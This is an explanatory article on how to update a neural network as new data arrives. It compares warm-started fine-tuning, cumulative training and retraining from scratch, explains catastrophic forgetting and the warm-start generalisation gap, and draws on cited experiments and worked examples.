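# Updating a neural network as data arrives, compared with retraining it from scratch

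## The ways to update a model when new data arrives

A neural network's output depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights, which are set from examples during training. In many working systems, new examples keep arriving after the network has been trained. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) lists finance, online advertising, recommendation and fraud detection as fields where this happens, and describes a social media site whose users may upload millions of new items a day. Sometimes the developers control the flow themselves. In active learning, they choose which unlabelled examples to pay someone to label, and each batch of labels enlarges the training set. When a new chunk of data (the portion that arrives at one time) comes in, developers can discard the old weights and train a new network on all the data, or they can continue training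 from the weights they have.

Continuing to train the existing network usually takes less compute than starting over, but the way training works can cause two different problems. The network may lose what it learned from earlier data, or it may fit all the data, old and new, and still do worse on examples it hasn't seen than a network trained from scratch.

### Weights, loss and minima

Take a network that sorts photographs into categories. For each labelled photograph it produces a prediction, and a formula turns the mismatch between prediction and label into a single number, the loss. Google's *Linear regression*, a page from an introductory course, breaks the standard procedure for lowering the loss, gradient descent, into a cycle: compute the loss at the current weights, find the direction that reduces it, move the weights a small amount that way, and repeat until the loss stops falling.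 At that point training has converged. In symbols:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For the same gradient, a rate of 0.3 moves the weights three times as far as a rate of 0.1. Training is slow if the rate is too low and often fails to converge if it is too high.

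Each step normally uses a small set of examples, called a minibatch, and an epoch is one full pass through the training set. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in minibatches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps. If another 1,000 examples arrive, an epoch over all the data takes 40 steps, while an epoch over only the new examples takes 20. If data arrives in ten equal chunks and each update runs for one epoch, training on all the data so far processes 55 chunks' worth of examples in total (1 + 2 + … + 10), while training on only the newest chunk each time processes 10.

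Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, so 40 correct out of 50 is 80 per cent. Developers measure it on the training examples and on test examples kept out of training. Test accuracy is what matters in use, because a network can match its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. Doing well on unseen examples is called generalisation.

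The loss can be pictured as a landscape, where position represents the weights and height represents the loss. Training moves the weights downhill until they settle in a minimum. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with one weight, the curve x·cos(πx) between −1 and 2. It has a shallow minimum near −0.3 and a much deeper one near 1.1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the ridge between them is at about 0.27. Small downhill steps from anywhere to the left of the ridge lead to the shallow minimum, and from anywhere to the right they lead to the deep one. The set of starting points from which training reaches a given minimum is called its basin, or basin of attraction, a term that *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) borrows from the study of dynamical systems.

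The starting weights have a large influence on where training ends, but they don't fully determine it, because real networks have many minima and the random variation between minibatches can move the weights out of one. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) compared pairs of training runs that began from the same pre-trained weights. The two runs in each pair generally finished in the same flat basin, with no barrier of higher loss on the straight line between their solutions.

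The training loss only approximates the loss on unseen data, and the two can have their lowest points at different weights. When the textbook chapter adds a small ripple to its curve to imitate the effect of finite data, the lowest point moves from about 1.1 to about 1.0. A bad minimum here is a set of weights at which training has converged with low training loss but which does worse on unseen data than other solutions that training could have reached.

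### Three procedures

When a new chunk of data arrives, developers choose the initial weights and the data to train on. A warm start uses the final weights from the previous round, while a cold start, or retraining from scratch, uses new random weights.

| Procedure | Starting weights | Data used | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | New random weights | All data so far | Cost: every update repeats the work of earlier ones |
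| New-data-only fine-tuning | Weights from the previous round | The latest chunk | Losing what the network learned from earlier chunks |
| Cumulative training | Weights from the previous round | Old and new chunks together | Lower test accuracy than a run from scratch, sometimes with little time saved |

*Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (2021) shows why people move away from retraining from scratch. One common routine retrains the model every day on a sliding window of recent days. With a four-day window, three of the four days of data were already used in the previous day's training. A representative job at Grubhub, a food-delivery company, took about three hours to train on 30 days of data, on a cloud machine that cost $12 an hour. Run daily, that comes to about $1,080 a month for one model. Grubhub's alternative keeps yesterday's weights and trains only on the new data.

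In practice, these methods are often combined. *GenPage* (2026), which describes a Netflix model that assembles the service's homepage, rules out daily retraining from scratch as "prohibitively expensive". The engineers periodically run a large training pass over a broad span of history. On the days between, they continue from the previous day's weights, training on a mix of the latest data and a sample of older data. Mixing stored old examples into training on new ones is called replay, and cumulative training amounts to replay that includes all the old examples.

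Storing the old data is seldom the main expense. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) estimate in *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast* that the hard disks to hold ImageNet21k, a large image collection, cost about a fiftieth as much as training one large image model on it once. Privacy can be a harder obstacle. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) list it as an unresolved problem for methods that keep raw examples in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning (training on data that arrives in sequence) for language models.

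### Stationary and shifting streams

The risk of an update depends partly on how the new chunk differs from the old ones. In a stationary stream, every chunk comes from the same distribution. A company gets such a stream if it has people label a random thousand photographs from a large archive each week. Ash and Adams simulate one by feeding a network 1,000 randomly chosen images at a time from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Truly stationary streams are rare outside the laboratory. Google gives the example of visitors to a web page, whose distribution may stay the same over a short window but varies with the seasons over a longer one.

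Everything else is a shifting stream, and two kinds of shift are worth distinguishing because they put different demands on the network. In the first, called a new domain or domain-incremental learning, the categories stay the same and the inputs change. Verwimp and colleagues build an example from shopping data. The old chunk holds product images from a shop's website in 123 categories, and the new chunk holds users' own photographs of the same products, with different lighting, angles and backgrounds.

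In the other case, the new data contains new classes. A shop starts to sell kinds of goods that its classifier has never had a label for, and the classifier must now recognise them as well as the old ones. Verwimp and colleagues imitate this by splitting the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 into 70 that the network learns first and 30 that arrive later. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021) reports that researchers generally consider this the hardest of the standard scenarios. Part of the difficulty is that the network has to choose among all the classes at once. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) illustrates this with handwritten digits that arrive two at a time. A system that knows which pair an image belongs to only has to decide between, say, zero and one, but in the class-incremental version it must choose among all ten digits.

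A recommender usually faces both shifting inputs and new items. On Netflix, for example, viewers' tastes change while the catalogue gains titles that the model has no viewing history for. Fine-tuning on only the new data is riskiest when the stream shifts, because the latest chunk may contain nothing like the earlier data. On a stationary stream, the latest chunk is at least a fair sample of the rest.

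### Two different failures

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier data caused by training on later data. The formal goal that Chen and colleagues set out makes the cause easy to see. If L₁, L₂, …, L_T are the losses on each chunk, a good model has weights w that make the whole sum small:

L₁(w) + L₂(w) + … + L_T(w)

Fine-tuning on only the new data lowers only the last term. The training loss doesn't include the other terms, so they can rise a lot without changing it.

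Cumulative training lowers the entire sum and fits the training data, but the resulting network can do worse on test data than one trained from scratch. Ash and Adams trained one network on half of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it, and a second network on all of it from random weights. Both reached maximum training accuracy, but the first, warm-started network did worse on test images. The warm-start gap is the test accuracy that a warm-started model loses relative to one trained from scratch on the same data, when both fit the training set. A change in the data cannot explain the gap in this experiment, because the two halves were random portions of a single dataset. Forgetting cannot explain it either, because the network still classified its old training examples correctly. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) describes the same effect as a loss of plasticity,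 the network's ability to learn from new data.

Forgetting and the warm-start gap require different tests and remedies. To detect forgetting, a developer compares the model's scores on old data before and after the update. This test can show no forgetting even when the warm-start gap is large, because measuring the gap requires training another model from scratch, which the update was meant to avoid. Replaying more old data reduces forgetting, but the gap can remain even when the developer replays every old example.

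### Why warm starts looked safe

For some models a warm start really is safe. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability, is the usual example, and Columbia University's *Convex optimization* lecture slides include its training problem among the convex ones. A loss f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its surface never dips below the surface:

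f(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b), for every λ between 0 and 1

Suppose training on such a loss settled at a point a while a lower point b existed elsewhere. By the inequality, every point on the line from a towards b would be lower than a, so a could not be a minimum. Every local minimum is therefore a global one, and, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Convexity* puts it, one cannot "get stuck". The same chapter notes that several points may be equally low, for instance when the bottom of the loss is flat, and in that case the starting point can still influence which of them training finds. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, a common practice, leaves a single lowest point.

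For convex models, then, the starting weights affect how long training takes but not how good the result is. *Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification* (2015), which deals with linear classifiers, describes warm starting as usually very helpful for reducing the computation an update needs, though except in special cases training must still pass over the full dataset at least once. When Ash and Adams ran their halves experiment with logistic regression, they found no significant damage from warm starting on any of three image datasets. In their figures, the warm-started model matches the fresh one in one comparison and trails it in the other five by at most 0.9 percentage points. These gaps may exist only because the runs stopped a little short of the exact minimum, so their results still depended slightly on the starting weights.

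People naturally applied the same reasoning to deep networks. Most of today's data was already there yesterday, so yesterday's solution should be close to today's, and starting from it should save time. People also had good experience with pre-training, where weights learned on one task give a useful start on another. But in the convex case, starting close to the solution only helps speed. Accuracy is protected because the final solution does not depend on the starting point, which is not guaranteed for deep networks.

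Ordinary training is known to be reliable, but this is only weak evidence about how well updating a trained network will work. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* tried several schemes for choosing random starting weights on two image networks, with six runs of each, and every run reached a solution that generalised well. Those runs all began from random weights, whereas weights that have already converged on a smaller dataset are a very particular starting point.

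### What an update has to achieve

Anyone who maintains a deployed network therefore needs to know how much test accuracy a warm start loses and how much computation it saves. A harder question is whether a change to the procedure can recover the accuracy without losing the saving. Ash and Adams searched over learning rates and minibatch sizes and found warm-started networks that matched the accuracy of fresh ones, but these took about as long to train, even without counting the search time. On the 70-then-30 split of CIFAR-100, Verwimp and colleagues found that plain cumulative training converged at about the same speed as training from scratch, so it does not guarantee faster training.

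They also matched the accuracy of a run from scratch with less than half the computation, at least for image classification with all the old data available. To do this, they changed the starting weights, the loss function, the choice of old examples and the learning-rate schedule together. Their comparison leaves out the computation already spent training the old model, which is right for someone who already has that model.

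One warm-start method may not suit every task. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* compared two warm-start regimes and found that the better one depended on the task. Small losses may also build up over many updates. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) studies trained memories that must absorb new sources over time, such as a clinic's memory that covers one patient record this month and two the next. It judges success by how many times a memory can be rebuilt from a warm start before its quality falls measurably below that of a memory retrained from scratch on the same material.

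## Why training only on new data erases earlier learning

Forgetting follows almost directly from how gradient descent works. The network uses the same weights for every example, old or new. When it trains only on new data, the loss leaves out the old examples, so the weights change to reduce errors on the new data, and predictions on the old examples shift as a side effect.

A first-order approximation shows when the shift does harm. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new chunk and g_old the gradient of the loss on the old one. A small step with learning rate η changes the old loss by about

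−η × (g_old · g_new)

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the two gradients point roughly the same way, the step lowers both losses. If they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises. A network that has just converged on the old chunk has a g_old close to zero, so the first few steps cost it very little. The cost mounts as the weights travel, because the old loss usually gets steeper the further they are from its minimum, while the new loss keeps pulling them on.

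### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on squared error. The old example has input (1, 0) and target 1, and the weights (1, 0) fit it exactly. A new example arrives with input (1, 1) and target 0, but the model predicts 1. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the error times that weight's input. Both inputs are 1, so training on the new example alone lowers both weights by the same amount until they sum to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). The model now predicts the new example correctly, but its prediction for the old example has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

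The model could have fit both examples, since the weights (1, −1) give 1 on the old example and 0 on the new one. But any two weights that sum to zero fit the new example equally well, and gradient descent on that example alone stops at the pair nearest its starting weights.

In general, fitting one new example exactly changes the old prediction by

(new target − new prediction) × (x_old · x_new) / (x_new · x_new)

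Here that is −1 × 1/2. The dot product x_old · x_new measures how much the two inputs overlap. If the new input were (0, 1) with target −1, the overlap would be zero. Only w₂ would change, the weights would immediately become (1, −1), and the old prediction would stay at 1. Inputs at right angles are called orthogonal, and they cause no forgetting in a linear model.

Training can also reach (1, −1) in the original example if it keeps going back to the old data. The table shows a model that fits each of the two examples exactly, one after the other.

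| Example just fitted | Weights | Old prediction (target 1) | New prediction (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| New | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Old | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| New | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Old | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| New | (0.875, −0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

Each return to the new example does half as much damage as the last, and the weights close in on (1, −1).

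For a given error on the new example, more overlap causes more forgetting. But when one set of weights can fit both examples, more overlap also makes that error smaller, because the model already handles the new input nearly correctly, so more overlap doesn't always mean more forgetting. Suppose the old example stays the same, the new input has length 1 and lies at an angle θ to the old one, and the weights (1, b) fit both. The starting error on the new example is b·sin θ, and correcting it moves the old prediction by b·sin θ·cos θ. This change is zero at 0° and 90° and largest at 45°, which is the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1).

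All of this assumes that one set of weights can fit both examples. If the new example were (1, 0) with target 0, no set could, and the old prediction would fall to 0.

### The addition experiments

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how abruptly a neural network can lose what it learned earlier. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the decade of work that followed, describes their experiment. ("Connectionist" is an older label for neural networks used as models of the mind.) They trained a network on the 17 "ones" addition facts, 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+2 up to 1+9, until it got them all right, and then on the 17 "twos" facts alone. Within one to five trials of the new training, its score on the ones facts fell from 100 to 20 per cent. After five more trials it was at 1 per cent, and by 15 trials the network could not answer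 any of them.

People forget too, but more slowly. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the first list faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task closer to the volunteers' task, it again forgot catastrophically. Researchers had known for years that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but had generally described this as mild or easy to avoid.

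Some of this forgetting is less complete than it looks. The early studies used a strict test, in which an old pattern counted as forgotten unless every output was within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long networks took to relearn the old material, and found that networks that had apparently lost everything could often recover it very quickly. Later researchers found cases where the loss was more severe.

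French traced this forgetting to overlapping internal representations. In an ordinary network, each input activates many hidden units (the units between input and output) and each unit responds to many inputs, so adjusting the weights for one pattern disturbs the others. His remedy, activation sharpening, raised the activity of the few most active hidden units and damped the rest, so that different patterns shared fewer weights. This cut forgetting considerably as long as there weren't too many patterns. But networks with such sparse codes also generalised worse to new examples, because sharing weights is also how a network applies what it learned from one example to another.

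Two results suggest that the collapse depends heavily on what the network already knows. McRae and Hetherington (1993) first trained networks on a random sample from a domain with strong regularities, and later learning then caused no interference. One explanation, based on the formula above, is that a network that already predicts new examples almost correctly has little error to correct, so training on them does little damage. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, returned to the addition task with a network of 16 weights, built so that it could learn the rule for adding binary numbers. He trained it for 2,000 steps on the ones facts and then 2,000 steps on the twos. The loss on both sets fell throughout both stages, so learning the twos also improved the ones. This is a special case, since the network's structure already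 contained most of the procedure for addition, but it shows that sequential training need not cause forgetting when old and new data follow the same rule and the network can represent it.

### What the linear theory proves

The two-weight example is a small instance of a general result. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed a linear model that trains to convergence on one chunk of data after another, starting each time from its previous weights and keeping no old data. They assumed that each chunk has too few independent examples to determine all the weights, so infinitely many weight settings fit it exactly, and that at least one setting of limited size fits every chunk. They also limited the size of the inputs, which only fixes the scale.

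Under these conditions, each round of training moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the current chunk. This move is perpendicular to the flat surface formed by all the weights that fit the chunk, so it never takes the weights further from the solution that fits everything. In the example above, the distance to (1, −1) shrinks from 1 to about 0.71 in the same step that ruins the old prediction. A model can therefore forget an old chunk while moving closer to weights that fit all of them.

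For two chunks, Evron and colleagues prove that there is no forgetting, whatever the labels, exactly when every angle between the spaces spanned by the two sets of inputs is either 0° or 90°. Otherwise, if the model alternates between the chunks for k rounds in total, the average squared error over both is at most

½ × (cos²θ)^(k−1) × (1 − cos²θ)

for the worst of the angles θ. After one pass over both chunks (k = 2), this gives 0.125 at 45° and only about 0.015 at 10° or 80°. After ten passes the bound at 45° has fallen below one millionth, while at 10° it is still about 0.008. Chunks that nearly coincide do little harm at first, but the small error they leave takes a long time to clear. An earlier analysis by Doan and colleagues had linked greater similarity to a greater risk of forgetting, and Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose upper bound in that analysis.

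With many chunks, how much the model forgets depends on their order. If the model sees each chunk only once, some sequences can in theory leave it with almost the largest possible average error on the earlier chunks. In the sequence constructed to show this, neighbouring chunks are similar, so the weights barely move towards the solution that fits all the chunks, and the last chunk conflicts with most of the others. If the chunks return in a fixed cycle, as with weekdays and weekends, the worst-case error shrinks towards zero. If the model draws them at random from a fixed collection, the expected error after k rounds of training, each on one chunk, is at most a constant divided by k, and that constant does not grow with the number of chunks in the collection.

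How far this carries over to deep networks is uncertain. The theory concerns error on noise-free training examples and treats a network's internal features as fixed. In very wide networks the features can stay almost fixed, but in ordinary networks they change during training. Later research has moved beyond linear regression, first to linear classification and then, in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026), to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number.

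### Stationary streams, new domains and new classes

In a stationary stream, the new chunk comes from the same distribution as the earlier data, so its gradient is, on average, the gradient of the whole loss. The network may fit particular old examples less well, but it should still do about as well on them as on unseen examples from that distribution. The main risk is a small chunk, because training to convergence on a few hundred examples can overfit them and lower accuracy on old and unseen data alike. The random ordering in Evron and colleagues' theory is the closest counterpart to this case and has the most favourable bound.

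A new domain does more damage, and how much depends on how far the inputs have shifted. When a shop's classifier moves from catalogue pictures to customers' own photographs, a shoe is still labelled a shoe, so weights that handle both kinds of picture probably exist. But training only on the new pictures does not favor those weights, and features that mattered only for the catalogue can drift. Every category still appears in the data, though, so each category's output continues to get correct examples.

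New classes take that protection away. A classifier's last layer usually has a separate set of weights for each class. It multiplies them by the features of the image, a list of numbers h that the earlier layers produce, to get a score for that class, and then converts all the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With the usual loss, the gradient for the weights of class c is

(p_c − t_c) × h

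where p_c is the predicted probability of the class, and t_c is 1 if the class is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a network that knows cats and dogs trains on a chunk that contains only foxes. For every fox picture, t is 0 for "cat". If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.3, the gradient is 0.3 × h, and the step lowers the cat score for any image whose features overlap with the fox's. The chunk has no cats, so nothing ever pushes the score back up. Meanwhile, the fox score rises on every step. In many networks the features that enter the last layer are never negative, which means that two images can share features but can't have opposing ones. Lowering the cat score on foxes therefore tends to lower it on cats as well.

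A network trained only on new data comes to favour recent classes, even where its features could still tell the old ones apart. Because the new data contains no old classes, this bias causes errors only when the network has to choose among all the classes, as it does in use.

Forgetting can also start below the output layer. In *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification*, Casciotti and Mesaros (2026) trained a network to recognise 30 kinds of sound, then added five more in each of four further stages without access to the earlier recordings. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks recordings that contain a sound above those that don't. On AudioSet, a large collection of sound clips, one method let the feature layers keep learning but reduced changes to the filters that mattered most for earlier sounds. With this method, scores on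 earlier stages fell by an average of 16.6 points. When they instead froze all the feature layers after the first stage and trained only the output layer, the drop was 0.5 points. The frozen network also came closest to a jointly trained reference model on the new sounds, scoring 5.5 points lower.

They conclude that forgetting happens mainly in the deeper layers, especially the output layer. But their numbers are also consistent with a different explanation, in which much of the damage may come from the features changing while the output weights for old classes stay the same. Their loss covers only the current stage's classes, so it doesn't directly push the old outputs down. Freezing the features removes the mismatch. This probably worked well here because the network had already learned features from 30 sounds in the same collection, and those features suited the other 20.

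### Which classes suffer most under replay

Replay trains the old outputs again on examples for which they are the correct answer. This substantially reduces forgetting, but it protects some old classes more than others. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026) measured this unevenness in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, using two standard image collections, CIFAR-100 and the harder Tiny-ImageNet. Each step added 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the classes. The network replayed 8, 20 or 40 per cent of the old training images, with the same share for every old class, and half of each minibatch came from old data. The researchers sampled 1,200 such steps.

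Each old class was scored by the share of its original accuracy that it had lost, so a class that falls from 80 to 40 per cent scores 0.5. On the second step of CIFAR-100, the gap between the most and the least forgotten class averaged 0.59. If both started at 80 per cent, that could mean one at 72 per cent and the other at about 25. On Tiny-ImageNet the gap was 0.70. The imbalance went beyond a few outliers, since the worse-hit half of the classes lost 0.25 to 0.28 more than the other half. In about 12 per cent of the steps, the least forgotten class did slightly better than when the network first learned it. An average over all the old data would hide most of these differences, so a developer who cares about particular classes has to check each one.

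The network forgets most about the classes whose stored images poorly represent the full set. During training, Tamajo and colleagues compared the last-layer gradient from a class's stored images with the gradient that all its original images would have given. When the difference worked against the network's performance on that class, the network tended to forget more of it. On CIFAR-100, the classes' ranking by this measure had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.88 with their ranking by forgetting, where 1 would be a perfect match. On Tiny-ImageNet the correlation was 0.56 to 0.68. Adding two measures, one of interference from the new classes and one of interference from the other old classes' stored images, raised it to between 0.72 and 0.77.

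The new classes seem to be part of the cause. When Tamajo and colleagues repeated the same step with different new classes and kept everything else fixed, a class's stored images became more misleading in the runs where the new classes interfered with it more. Resemblance between old and new classes before training, which an earlier study had proposed as the explanation, is a weaker guide. By the third step on Tiny-ImageNet, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.25. These results don't prove that the last-layer measures cause the forgetting. The measures are also hard to use for deciding in advance which old images to keep, because they are available only once training on the new classes has begun.

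### An early test on deep networks

Most of the early work used very small networks, but Käding, Rodner and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-tuning Deep Neural Networks in Continuous Learning Scenarios*, tested whether a deep image network could learn from a long series of small updates. They took AlexNet, pre-trained on the large ImageNet collection, and fine-tuned it on ten categories from one of two smaller datasets. Then they added five more categories in batches of 25 images, with each batch containing a single category. After each batch arrived, they trained the network further from its latest weights. They averaged the results over nine versions of the experiment.

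When training used no old images, the network overfitted each new batch and failed completely, as expected from the mechanism when a batch contains a single category. When training mixed old and new images, the network stayed accurate. It did about as well when each update used only old images, because each new batch joined the old data one update later.

Käding and colleagues also found that half an epoch per update was enough, and that accuracy clearly dropped only at a tenth of an epoch. When they gave a tenth of the new images wrong labels, accuracy fell by about 2 per cent. By the end of the series, the continually updated network was about as accurate as one fine-tuned in a single step on all the data, so they concluded that continuous fine-tuning works without significant loss.

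Later work has supported Käding and colleagues' finding about old data but weakened their broader conclusion. Both networks in their comparison started from the same ImageNet weights, so without a network trained from random weights, the experiment could not have revealed a warm-start gap. They expected a warm start to make training more robust against bad local minima, but when Ash and Adams compared warm-started and randomly initialized networks three years later, the warm-started network performed worse.

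## Why training on all the data can still give a worse model

Cumulative training avoids forgetting but can still leave a warm-start gap. Ash and Adams measured this gap for several kinds of model by training each on a random half of the data and then on all of it.

### Half the data, then all of it

The experiments used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network with shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, and a multilayer perceptron, a plainer three-layer network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They also included logistic regression, whose loss is convex. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

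Ash and Adams trained each model with SGD, the ordinary minibatch form of gradient descent, and again with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The table shows the percentage of held-out images that the models trained with Adam classified correctly.

| Model | Images | After half the data | Warm start, all data | From scratch, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
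| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Perceptron | CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 36.1 | 39.4 |
| Perceptron | CIFAR-100 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Perceptron | SVHN | 67.5 | 69.4 | 76.7 |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 33.8 |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-100 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | SVHN | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.4 |

Doubling the CIFAR-10 data raised the ResNet's accuracy by 7.5 points when training started afresh, but by only 3.9 when it continued from the earlier weights. The extra images gave the warm-started perceptron almost no improvement, although they raised a fresh perceptron's accuracy by 3.3 points. Across both optimisers, the warm start was 0.9 to 7.3 points less accurate in eleven of the twelve neural network comparisons. The exception was the ResNet trained with Adam on SVHN, an easier dataset, where the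 two were level.

Apart from one supplementary experiment with a schedule, Ash and Adams used no data augmentation (random flips, crops and similar changes to the training images) and no learning-rate schedule (a plan for lowering the rate during training). The fixed rate was 0.001 in the runs above. The accuracies are low as a result, and the gaps may be smaller for better-trained networks. In *DASH*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2024) fed CIFAR-10 to a ResNet-18 in 50 chunks, using a standard training recipe. The fresh network reached 94.7 per cent, and the gap was only 0.4 points.

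Ash and Adams tested whether regularisation, meaning any addition to training that discourages overfitting, would close the gap. They tried a penalty on squared weights, a penalty on over-confident predictions, and training on images altered to fool the network, applying each in both rounds. A gap remained every time. The strongest weight penalty raised accuracy a lot, but the warm-started ResNet still averaged 63.9 per cent, against 72.7 per cent for one trained from scratch with the same penalty.

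The gap was larger when the first portion made up a smaller share of the final dataset, which is a problem for anyone who starts with a little data and expects much more.

### Many small chunks

Ash and Adams trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images that arrived 1,000 at a time. In each round, a warm-started network fit all the images received so far much faster than one that started from random weights, but its accuracy fell further behind as the data accumulated. A recurrent network, a type that reads text word by word, showed the same pattern on film reviews that arrived 1,000 at a time.

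Shin and colleagues ran similar streams of 50 chunks, again without augmentation or a schedule, and stopped each round when the network classified 99.9 per cent of its training images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the warm-started ResNet-18 finished with 63.5 per cent accuracy and the fresh one with 67.3. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the warm-started network reached 9.6 per cent and the fresh one 25.7. In the last Tiny-ImageNet round, the warm-started network trained for about 3,400 steps and the fresh one for about 30,200.

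Stopping training on the early data before the network converges may not prevent the loss in accuracy. Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on half of CIFAR-10, saved the weights every five epochs, and started a run on the full set from each saved version. Even a few epochs on half the data lowered the final accuracy.

### What a bad minimum can mean

The warm-started network and the one retrained from scratch finish with similar training losses, so the warm-started one is worse only on unseen examples. This differs from the one-weight landscape, where the shallow dip has a higher loss than the deep valley.

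"Minimum" is also imprecise here, because the usual classification loss keeps shrinking as the network grows more confident and never quite reaches zero. In practice, training ends somewhere in a large region of weights that fit the data, and the question is why a warm start ends in a worse part of that region.

Ordinary training can reach weights that fit all the training data but do poorly on new data, as Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They made copies of the training images with some pixels blanked out, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network until it had memorised them. Then they switched to the original images with the true labels. With plain SGD on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 that started this way reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images and 56.0 per cent on the test images. When it started from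 random weights, it also reached 100 per cent on the training images, but 84.8 per cent on the test images.

The network that had memorised random labels changed little in the second stage. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between a network's weights before and after training on the true labels, as a fraction of the size of the final weights. It was 0.21 for this network and 0.95 for the one that started from random weights. Similarly, in the two-weight example, gradient descent stopped at the nearest pair of weights that fitted the new data, although there was a better pair further away. A network that already computes something complicated can fit the true labels with a small change to its weights, which leaves most of the complexity in place.

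Changes to the training method removed the damage. Liu and colleagues tried augmentation, a penalty on squared weights, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Any one of them brought the network to within about four points of its freshly initialised counterpart, and any two to within one point. With all three, both networks reached 95.3 per cent. Ash and Adams found a clear gap even with a weight penalty. The learning rate is a likely reason for the difference, since Liu and colleagues began each stage at 0.1, a hundred times the rate in most of Ash and Adams's runs.

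Pretraining on random labels is a much harsher start than pretraining on a random half of the correctly labeled data. The experiment shows that training can reach bad solutions, but not that every warm start leads to one for the same reason.

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) studied a milder kind of bad start. They borrowed the idea from biology, where a kitten with one eye covered during a certain early period never recovers normal vision in that eye. They blurred the CIFAR-10 images for the first part of training, by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again, and then trained for 160 more epochs on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network finished clearly worse than one trained only on sharp images, with up to three times the error. A 40-epoch spell of blur did the most harm when it began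 about 30 epochs into training, and little or none when it began late.

The type of early data mattered too. Networks recovered fully from early training on upside-down images or shuffled labels, and pure noise did less harm than blurred images. Achille and colleagues suggest that noise gives a network nothing to learn, while blurred images lead it to learn, wrongly, that pictures have no fine detail. The networks trained on blurred images relied more on their later layers, and their middle layers, which normally process medium-sized patterns, stayed underdeveloped even after sharp images returned.

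*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) describes a warm-started network as "trapped in a low-generalization basin". Achille and colleagues doubted a similar explanation for their networks, which were first trained on blurred images. If there were a single bad basin, a network would either fall into it and score badly or escape and score well, but final accuracy declined smoothly as the blur lasted longer. Their results fit better with a range of end points, some worse than others.

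Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, connected the two lines of work by treating a small subset of clean images as another kind of deficient early training data. He trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2 per cent of the training set, and then on the full set for 160 epochs. This reduced accuracy much more than heavily corrupted images did, but resetting the learning rate to its starting value removed the loss. Smaller subsets reduced accuracy more, in line with Ash and Adams's result for the size of the first portion.

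### New examples dominate the gradient

To look for an explanation, Ash and Adams measured the average gradients from the old and new images separately during the second round of their halves experiment. In the warm-started network, the new images had much larger gradients.

The output-layer formula from the discussion of new classes explains most of this, because an example that the network already classifies confidently has almost no error (p − t). Suppose the training set has 900 old examples, each with a probability of 0.99 on the correct class, and 100 new ones with a probability of 0.6. The errors on the correct class add up to 900 × 0.01 = 9 for the old examples and 100 × 0.4 = 40 for the new. If the features are of similar size, the new examples supply about four-fifths of the total gradient magnitude, though this ignores direction, and gradients can partly cancel. In a fresh network,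 every example starts with a large error, so the new examples supply only about a tenth.

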